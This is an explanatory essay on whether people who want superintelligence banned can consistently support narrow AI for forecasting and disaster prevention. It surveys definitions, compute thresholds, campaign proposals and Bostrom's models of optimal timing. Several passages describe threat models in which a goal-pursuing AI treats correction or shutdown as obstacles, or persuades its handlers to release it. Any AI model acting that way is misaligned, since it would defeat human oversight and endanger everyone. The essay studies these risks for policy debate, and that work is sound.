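# Narrow AI for Forecasting and Disaster Prevention, and Whether Warnings About Superintelligence Can Leave It Out

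## What makes an AI system narrow, general or superintelligent

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to do a task from data or experience, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. Some researchers and campaigners, including the signatories of a public Statement on Superintelligence, want governments to prohibit superintelligence, a possible future form of AI that would far exceed humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They usually add that they do not object to specialised software that protects the public from natural hazards. Suppose one program predicts which asteroids will hit the Earth and another designs a way to stop them. Can someone who wants superintelligence banned consistently support both?

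The prediction program is easy to classify. It takes in telescope measurements and returns an orbit and a probability of impact, and people decide how to respond. The design program is harder to classify because the description leaves out how it works. It might be an optimiser that only searches for spacecraft trajectories. Or it might be a general model, like those behind today's chatbots, that an engineer has asked for a mission plan but that could also draft a contract or look for security holes in a bank's software. A supporter of the ban would need to know what else the program can do and how much it does without people.

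### Breadth, performance and autonomy

People conflate three properties when they call an AI system "powerful". Breadth is how many kinds of task the system can handle, performance is how well it handles them, and autonomy is how much it acts on its own. A system can rank high on one and low on the others.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale that grades breadth and performance separately. A system is narrow if it does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is graded against adults who have the relevant skill: a "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A superhuman system can still be narrow, as are the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold,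 which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. A superintelligent system is both superhuman and general, and the paper listed none in 2023.

A narrow (or specialised) AI is one that developers build and train for one task or field, such as finding moving objects in telescope images. It may be superhuman at that task and useless at others. A general AI can handle many unrelated kinds of task, including ones that nobody specifically trained it for. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes the two by predictability. A top chess program may play moves that no person could foresee, but it will only play chess. A general model can also surprise its developers by doing kinds of things they didn't expect. GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text, and it gained abilities they had not intended because predicting text from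 many fields requires many skills. A simple training task can therefore produce a very broad system, so a training task that sounds narrow is poor evidence that the system is narrow.

Autonomy separates tools from agents. A tool AI answers, predicts or designs while people decide and act, and it may be narrow or general. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little human direction. The two lie on a spectrum, and usage varies. Aguirre includes some narrow agents that people can reliably control in "tool AI". Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as partly a design choice. The same model can serve as a consultant that responds on request or as something closer to an agent, and designers need not give it as much autonomy as it could support.

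Autonomy matters little if a system can't affect anything. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems on scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to software tools, both get 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board, while Claude could operate a web browser and send commands to other programs. AlphaGo therefore gets 1 for "efficacy" and Claude gets 3. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy but only 2 for breadth, so it is a good example of an agent that is still narrow.

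Here is roughly where some familiar systems fall:

| System | Breadth | Performance | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | One game | Beats every human | Chooses its own moves, with no effect outside the game |
| Protein-structure predictor | One scientific task | Above the best specialists | Returns a structure for researchers to use |
| Weather model | The atmosphere | Hard to compare with people | Returns a forecast; officials issue the warnings |
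| Chatbot | Writing, translation, coding, advice and much else | Uneven across tasks | Replies to requests |
| Coding agent | Software, and much that a computer can reach | Expert at many tasks | Plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps |

The weather model is hard to compare with human performance because nobody computes the state of the global atmosphere by hand. A more useful comparison is with older forecasting programs based on physics. The model is still narrow. Morris and colleagues list protein folding under "AI as an Expert", one step below a full agent, because the AI leads the work and the human gives guidance. But a structure from the protein predictor has no effect until a researcher uses it, and this seems more important for judging danger.

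The last two rows can describe the same model. Giving a chatbot a browser, a memory and permission to run code turns it into an agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that such additions can change a system's profile considerably without changing the underlying model. A label such as "tool" therefore describes a model in a particular deployment and can become outdated without any new training.

Some researchers object to the word "general". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at the tasks that evolution made important to them and overlook the rest. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is weak compared with a program that is not particularly difficult to write. They add that researchers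 have no agreed meaning for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the common name for general AI at about human level, and that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating on some tasks than by attempting all of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

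The dispute is a minor problem for a ban on superintelligence, which needs only a relative difference in breadth. A chatbot is far broader than a chess engine, whether or not either is truly general. Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead to judge systems by how quickly they learn new tasks. That is more awkward for the ban's supporters, because a system that does one job today but can learn another in an afternoon is hard to call narrow.

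### Superintelligence and today's models

Definitions of superintelligence generally require a system to be capable across many domains, but they differ on how capable it must be. Morris and colleagues require a general system that outperforms every individual human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires one that outperforms large organisations. The system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. It must do so in virtually every domain, and the report explicitly excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants the development of superintelligence stopped, uses a different test. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on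 the website If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system could meet that definition and still be mediocre at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

As of December 2026, general models do original work at the frontier of several fields. Genewein and colleagues' examples include constructing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow; translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. No system yet meets their definition of superintelligence.

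### Training compute, and what 10^24 FLOP means

Lawmakers cannot easily measure a model's breadth or performance before it exists, but they can count its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations developers use to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware.) The totals are long, so policy documents write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as large.

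An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed. At that speed, one chip would take about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would take about twelve days. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run in its published estimates, at about 5 × 10^26.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an indirect proxy for risk, but recommends counting FLOP because regulators can measure compute objectively and step in early, whereas tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures that nobody thought to test for. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". A United States executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26, according to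 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24, a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate. Other proposals would set the limit as high as 10^27, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

That range spans a factor of a thousand, but training compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. Models that stay under a fixed compute limit can also be more capable every year, because the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds annually, according to estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues.

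A FLOP count also doesn't measure how broad a system's abilities are. Specialised systems tend to use less compute. Among AI models for biology, Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models, which learn from biological sequences in general, use about ten times the compute of the largest models in the specialised group, which includes AlphaFold. But this is a tendency in one field, and a large enough narrow model would cross a compute limit just as a chatbot does.

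### Why warnings of extinction concern general, goal-pursuing systems

The argument that AI could kill everyone is about systems that combine breadth, high performance and autonomy, which Aguirre calls the "triple intersection". Such a system might pursue a goal slightly different from what people want, either because they specified it badly or because training instilled something else. A capable planner will treat human attempts to correct it or switch it off as obstacles to that goal. If it is also better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and engineering, it can defeat those attempts, even without any malice. Mary-Anne Williams, in *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, says the danger is "perfect obedience to imperfect goals" and gives the example of a system that sets out to end climate change and concludes that the most direct way is to eliminate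 the species responsible. Several steps of the argument can be doubted, but all of them require a system that can plan across many fields and act on its plans. An asteroid predictor can do neither, however far it outperforms astronomers, and making it more accurate does not bring it any closer. Morris and colleagues accordingly expect extinction-level concerns to arise mostly at the top two levels of general AI. They think the risks of narrow systems come mainly from what people do with them, by accident or on purpose.

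So a person who fears superintelligence for these reasons can support the asteroid predictor without contradiction, and the deflection designer too if it really is a specialised tool. Whether that position is useful in practice depends on three further points, all disputed.

One question is sufficiency, or how much protection specialised systems can give. If deflecting an asteroid or stopping a pandemic turns out to need general AI, a ban on it would lead to deaths that its supporters have to take into account. Another is separability, the engineering question of whether developers can advance narrow systems without also advancing general ones. They may find that the best forecasting or design tool is a general model given a specialised task, or that work on narrow systems directly helps them build general ones. A third is enforceability, the legal question of whether inspectors could tell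 a permitted trajectory optimiser from a forbidden general model. They would probably have to do this while both were still in training on the same kind of chips, and the developer would have every reason to describe a general model as a trajectory optimiser.

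## The case for banning superintelligence and keeping narrow tools

The best-known version of this position is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In one sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. A short preamble opens in favour of AI: "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." The institute objects that many leading companies are pursuing superintelligence alongside these tools.

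Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the institute now counts 71,390 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which Hardin (2026) compiled for the institute, includes statements from several signatories who distinguish tools from superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants people to develop powerful tools rapidly to cure diseases and solve practical problems. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt adds national security to these uses. The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further than the preamble and calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", because controllable tools can deliver the benefits of AI more reliably and safely. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher,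 doesn't regard the proposal as a ban in the usual sense. In his view, it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction.

The institute's definition of superintelligence varies. In the press release, it is AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, but in the preamble it is "essentially all", so a model could meet the first definition well before the second. The institute also oversold its poll. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure is apparently everyone who did not endorse the current lack of regulation. A smaller majority, 64%, thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

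### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had worked out the position in much more detail in March 2025. He wants governments to stop anyone from building certain kinds of AI, which he calls closing the "gates" to them, and to encourage nearly everything else. He judges systems by autonomy, generality (breadth) and intelligence (performance at cognitive tasks), deliberately matching the initials AGI.

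In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on what to build instead, Aguirre explains how the danger grows as these properties combine. The least problematic systems are strong in only one of them. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but does nothing else, a small language model is broad but not very capable, and AlphaGo is superhuman at a single game. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but riskier, and will take "major efforts to manage". Aguirre would prohibit systems with all three and wants developers to take enormous care with anything that comes close. He doesn't claim that every permitted system is harmless. A chainsaw, he writes, can injure its owner, but it isn't inherently unsafe in the way that a pet tiger is.

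The asteroid programs differ in which of the three properties they have. The impact predictor and an optimiser that only searches for spacecraft trajectories are highly capable, but each does one narrow task and takes no action. If the software also flies the interceptor without human direction, it is both highly capable and autonomous, though still narrow. A general model that drafts a mission plan on request is capable and general, but not autonomous. If that model ran the whole mission for several months, with permission to rewrite its own software and buy computing time, it would have all three properties. Aguirre would rule out only this last system.

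A weakness of the scheme is that systems with two of the properties can be very close to having the third, since a capable chatbot needs only the right connections to become an agent. Aguirre responds by demanding "meaningful and guaranteed" human control. He says people should make the important decisions, and where a system acts by itself, its developer should give a numerical probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number. Engineers already publish expected failure rates for other safety-critical machines. For AI, Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs that a program has a given property, such as that a person can switch it off. He concedes that in 2025 researchers could produce such proofs only for short programs and simple properties. He also suggests building broad systems from several parts, none of them close to AGI, so that people can monitor what passes between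 them.

Limits on computing power would back up these rules. Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at their rated speed. An orbit calculation would fall far below both limits. Developers who combine all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, while those who build more limited systems would get some legal protection.

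### Where other campaigners draw the line

In its *FAQ*, PauseAI, a volunteer movement that organises protests, says it wants to stop only the development of the largest general-purpose systems. The pause would last until researchers know how to build provably safe AI and that AI is under democratic control. Almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. PauseAI bases the restriction on size and generality, and does not define "narrow".

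ControlAI, a British-linked campaign group, is less interested in breadth than in whether developers can predict what a system will do.

ControlAI's staff wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan in three phases. Countries would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions to keep rivalry from breaking the ban, and then develop "transformative AI under human control". Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the plan that October on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He wants AI developers to show before deployment what a system will not be able to do, just as engineers calculate how much weight a bridge can carry before they build it. This is easy for a network that learns only from cancer scans and cannot run code, and fairly easy for AlphaFold, which only handles proteins.

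Miotti thinks developers could in principle set such bounds for a general system too. They might show, for example, that a model has never seen any chemistry data and has not inferred chemistry from its other training data. An asteroid tracker would easily pass this test, and a system that designs deflections might pass even if it were fairly broad. But the plan has other conditions too. starship006 (2024), a blogger who considers the conditions fairly burdensome, lists all four: no AI that improves AI, none that can break out of its environment, none without known bounds, and none that reaches superhuman level at general tasks. Miotti says the rule against AI improving AI would still let people improve AI themselves and let Nvidia use AI to design chips. The rule is meant to stop cases like GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5. When Miotti gave the interview, AI companies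 were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to stop much sooner. *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares says that a freeze would not require ordinary people to give up ChatGPT, self-driving cars or relatively narrow medical AI that could lead to "miracle cures". Yudkowsky was more restrictive in his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He was willing to consider one exception, for AI that learns only biology and biotechnology, never sees text from the internet, and stops short of talking or planning, but he would have dropped it if it complicated the ban.

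MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes how such an exception might work. A weak model would read medical papers and translate the facts in them into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second model on those facts alone, because the papers themselves mention the wider world and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. The second model should learn medicine without learning about human psychology, programming or the existence of people who might shut it off. The developers would abandon the project at the first warning sign, of the sort that the 2024 model Claude 3 Opus already showed, rather than try fixes until the sign disappeared.

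MIRI doesn't expect the second model to stay narrow if developers keep making it more capable. It writes, "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world", and expects a model that keeps improving at medicine to eventually start reasoning about that world. Some subjects bring the danger on sooner, and MIRI's guesses include programming, AI research, human psychology, predicting individual people and game theory. It would rather nobody attempted the medical project at all, since it would trust at most ten or so people to run it.

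| Proposal | What it would stop | General systems at about human level | When the ban could end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Not mentioned | On scientific consensus about safety and strong public support |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Allowed under firm human control | When humanity as a whole deliberately chooses to go on |
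| PauseAI | More powerful general systems | Existing models stay legal | When AI is provably safe and under democratic control |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, and AI that improves AI | Allowed if developers can bound them | After at least 20 years |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Further advanced AI development | Today's chatbots can stay | After a long period |

The disagreement about human-level systems is mainly about how much safety margin to leave. Aguirre allows general systems at human level, but not ones that both match the best humans and act with full autonomy. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) gives MIRI's reason for stopping earlier. It compares AI developers to people driving towards a cliff in fog, who should brake now because nobody knows where the edge is. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to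 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Engineers designing an asteroid mission could probably use a general model somewhat better than today's under Aguirre's rules, but under MIRI's they would have to use existing general models or build a specialised program.

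A related group wants to delay superintelligence, with an expected end to the delay. According to Rodriguez and Cox, in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China agree to a verified deal that postpones superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises.

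### Is the position consistent?

Supporting one kind of AI would undercut a warning about another if both had the features that the warning is about. An asteroid tracker shares one of those features, the way it is built. In the interview with Bateman, Soares starts by saying that developers of modern AI adjust huge numbers of parameters without understanding the result, so a system can end up with drives that nobody intended.

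If the tracker is a neural network, it too may have learned something its developers did not intend, such as treating a satellite's trail as an asteroid. A resulting false alarm or missed object could be very serious, so there is good reason to check the tracker's output. But the tracker would not compete with people for resources, which is how Soares expects unintended goals to become deadly. Someone who accepts all of his argument can therefore still want more and better trackers.

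People already take a similar position on nuclear technology. A patient can consistently take radioactive iodine for a thyroid disease and campaign against nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Scher describes it, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and, as compensation, may use nuclear power.

The comparison works less well for general models. Scher points out that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous, whereas nuclear energy has a peaceful side that is fairly distinct from the weapons. A hospital that improves its radiotherapy gets no closer to a bomb, but a developer who makes a general model better at engineering may also make it better at breaking into computers. Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. But inspectors can measure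 how enriched a sample is, and Miotti complains in the Future of Life Institute interview that AI has no such measure.

Nuclear weapons also differ from superintelligence in ways that make the warning stronger. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, observes that a nuclear weapon is a tool that a person must decide to use, while a superintelligent agent could pursue its own objectives without anyone's permission. Scher adds that nuclear weapons give their owner a strategic advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. Governments that believed this would have less reason to cheat on a ban than they have with nuclear weapons. Many currently don't believe it, and Scher lists other obstacles: private companies rather than governments own the technology, and far more money is at stake than there was when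 countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Supporters of this position often word it too loosely. ChatGPT is on Soares's list of things that people could keep, and it isn't narrow. He defends narrow AI plus the general AI that already exists, so "ban general AI and keep the narrow tools" would misdescribe his policy. And if MIRI is right that a medical model eventually becomes general when developers push it far enough, then people who share its fears can support narrow AI only up to some level of ability, which will depend on the subject. Orbit prediction involves none of the subjects that MIRI thinks are especially dangerous, so there seems to be plenty of room to improve it. Software that forecasts wars is a harder case, since it would presumably benefit from game theory and from predicting what particular leaders will do.

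### What the tools could deliver, and what they would cost

Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by giving up superintelligence. He would leave physics to physicists, and medicine to biologists, chemists and doctors, and give them all powerful tools. Many of the most capable scientific systems are narrow and need far less computing power than his limits allow.

This is plausible for a task like predicting protein structures, but Aguirre offers no estimate of how much narrow tools would achieve compared with superintelligence. Since he wrote, general models have become much more useful to researchers and now do original work in several fields. A policy that allowed only narrow tools would lose these benefits, but Aguirre's could keep many of them, since his gates allow general and highly capable systems as long as people stay in control.

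A speaker in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* calls progress in oncology an urgent and noble use of capital and talent, but doubts that a race to superintelligence is the best place to put them. The speaker's father died of cancer more than a decade ago, and the medical literature shows that the survival rate has hardly changed since. The question about priorities is fair, but someone could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a decade of work by talented people with improving tools has apparently made little difference.

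Supporters concede that their policy has drawbacks. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases will take longer and calls this "a real cost". Asked whether people can manage powerful tools, he answers with "a clear...maybe", and in Keep the Future Human he describes several ways they might fail. A capable model could do the work of a team of chemists for someone who wants to make a weapon but could never have hired the team. Users can remove a model's safeguards once they have a copy, so he would strongly restrict what developers may release publicly. He also expects more scams and fake videos, large job losses over years even without AGI, and systems that learn to manipulate each user individually. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that at current rates AI would automate the vast majority of labour even if nobody built superintelligence.

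Aguirre's cautious optimism was about tools comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025, and that standard is already out of date. In April 2026, as Miotti recounts, the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The head of the US National Security Agency said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Mythos is not a superintelligence by any of the usual definitions, so a ban on superintelligence alone would not have covered it. Aguirre's scheme would at least require major efforts to manage such a model, but he says much less about those efforts than about the gates.

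### Why wait

Aguirre argues that even if superintelligence would bring some enormous benefit that no tool can, people could still have it later, once they know how to build it safely, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. Soares compares the risk to a bridge in a city centre that engineers think has a 25% chance of collapsing. Whatever the bridge's benefits, the city would close it and build a better one. Some people who work on AI put the chance that it kills everyone at about 25%, and Soares thinks that this is too low. He also thinks that humanity won't get to learn from a failure, as chemists learned from earlier ones who poisoned themselves, because a superintelligence that escapes control would leave nobody to try again.

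The argument depends on how much safer superintelligence would become during the wait. Let *p* be the probability of extinction if someone builds it now, and *q* the probability if they build it after a delay. The delay reduces the risk by *p* − *q*, and is worthwhile if this reduction outweighs the delay's downsides. If *p* is 25% and research during the delay lowers *q* to 5%, the risk falls by 20 percentage points. If the research made no progress and developers went ahead anyway, *p* − *q* would be zero, and humanity would have gained only some extra years. This favors the Statement's conditions over a fixed date, because the conditions would keep the ban in place for as long as *q* remained high.

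Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone can prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it, as the Marketing AI Institute reports. If nobody can, the first condition for lifting the ban is impossible to meet. The ban might then stay in place forever, and Aguirre can no longer promise that the benefits will come later. Aguirre hopes to solve this problem with mathematical proofs, and Miotti with bounds that developers must calculate in advance, but neither method yet works for a large general model. Ball's objection doesn't make it any safer to go ahead, though, because if building superintelligence is the only possible test, the test puts everyone on Earth at risk.

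Waiting also requires the ban to hold. Miotti argues that governments can enforce one now because advanced AI needs specialised chips and data centres that use as much power as a small city. As algorithms improve and chips become more efficient, the resources needed may shrink within a few years until nobody can monitor them. The institutions enforcing the ban would have to become more intrusive to keep the risk from rising.

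Aguirre writes that if humanity waits, "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards. The exceptions are people who die in the meantime from diseases a superintelligence might have cured or disasters it might have prevented.

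## The case that general AI is needed to prevent catastrophe

Some philosophers and AI developers doubt that narrow tools can protect people well enough. They argue that a world without superintelligence isn't safe, because people will keep dying of disease, and a war or an engineered pandemic could still end civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the technology could wipe out humanity, has also developed this argument in detail.

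### Risks that build up and risks that come once

An early version of this case, in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concerns whether superintelligence arrives before or after advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and which people could use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, but a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can help people deal with nanotechnology. If each carried a 10% chance of extinction, facing both in turn would give a total risk of 19%, while a superintelligence that made nanotechnology safe would leave only its own 10%. Bostrom concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

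This relies on his assumption that someone will eventually build superintelligence. If a ban on superintelligence held forever, the total risk in the example would also be 10%, all of it from nanotechnology, and the order of inventions would no longer matter.

In the 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines it, comes from remaining in a situation and grows with time. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and a slower move does not in itself change the risk. The move to superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example. If superintelligence would end state risks, they are a reason to reach it sooner, but the step risk is a reason to prepare first.

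Which consideration matters more depends on the size of the risks. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks to be low compared with the step risk from AI. He therefore thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, since it would bring superintelligence sooner and let developers build it by brute force with less understanding. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the book's arguments, includes its principle of "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. An asteroid tracker is an obvious candidate for speeding up. The map also includes an argument for starting research on superintelligence early, on the grounds that society will prepare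 seriously only once a large research effort is under way.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the reading-group guide, thinks Bostrom may have underestimated the state risks. Astronomers can detect roughly 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of any alien civilisation. Something apparently stops almost all civilisations from spreading through space, and if that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, the future is more dangerous than the known hazards suggest. The obstacle probably isn't a hostile superintelligence, because one that spread through space would be visible too. A commenter replied that the known hazards don't look nearly deadly enough to be that obstacle, which suggests that it is behind us. These arguments would be difficult to quantify, but they make it harder to defend a confident claim that state risks are low.

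### Bostrom's 2026 model

The 2014 book also notes that speed looks better to someone who cares only about people already alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from that view. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might get a better surgeon by waiting, but might die first.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true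 when *x* is below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

The 97% is the risk at which the average number of remaining years breaks even, which doesn't make it an acceptable risk. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which also breaks even on average. The 97% figure also leaves out the option of building superintelligence later, when it may be safer.

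Bostrom's next model adds this option. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it today, and let *r* be the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. The yearly chance of death is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

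where ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Roughly speaking, people should wait as long as another year of research makes the launch safer by more than their chance of dying in that year. For a starting risk of 25%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
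| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 19% |
| 20% | 4.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.4 years | 1.0% |

The delays in the table are short when research is slowest, because waiting achieves little, and when it is fastest, because the work is soon done. They are longest when the starting risk is very high and research moves at a moderate pace.

These delays are probably too short, because the model applies the same 2.5% annual chance of dying to everyone. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people alive today will die decades from now. Using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the delay in the second row from 2.8 years to about 13.5. This overcorrects somewhat, because today's population would age during the delay, but it shows how much the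 delay depends on the simplified death rate.

Discounting future years by 3% a year, so that distant ones count for less, lengthens the same delay from 2.8 years to 4.8. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the delay shrinks to just over a month. Risk aversion lengthens it again.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then increasingly slow. The best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system is finished, and in many cases to finish it sooner than developers otherwise would. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests could help to decide when the pause should end, though he assumes they are so crude that a system with a 20% chance of causing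 catastrophe would pass 80% of the time.

A late pause is useful only if developers can safely study the finished system. In his early paper, Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it, even if it ran on an isolated computer and could communicate only by text. People who share that worry want the pause to come before anyone builds the system, even though research is slower then.

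The model also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Interests also differ among people alive today, since someone who is old or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy teenager. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, finds arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

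Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could backfire, though he doesn't recommend a particular policy. A pause might drive development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. He prefers that a leading developer use up its lead taking extra precautions, but concedes that any such lead is currently a matter of months.

One part of the paper helps the case for narrow AI. If medicine greatly reduced deaths without superintelligence, delaying superintelligence would do much less harm. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. He accepts that AI weaker than AGI could produce such a breakthrough, but he gives no probability for it and thinks it more plausible if AGI is still several decades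 away.

### Whether narrow tools can deliver

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that specialised medical AI won't bring breakthroughs on that scale. They work at Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents. They think medicine is held back mainly because the world economy is too small and lacks the industries that radically new treatments would need.

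They give the example of the MRI scanner, which nobody could have mass-produced in 1925, however much they spent on medical research. A scanner needs superconducting coils cooled by liquid helium, and there were no reliable helium plants or distribution networks until mid-century. It also needs sensitive radio electronics, which were very underdeveloped until the 1940s, and affordable computers fast enough to turn the signals into images, which arrived in the 1970s. Similarly, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it reached few patients until wartime engineers worked out how to produce it in bulk, using methods from the manufacture of explosives, aviation fuel and rubber.

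On this reasoning, a protein predictor such as AlphaFold matters far less to health than general agents that could do the engineering, quality control, administration and construction for whole industries. The same applies to disasters, because even with a perfect forecast of a pandemic, vaccines would still have to be manufactured.

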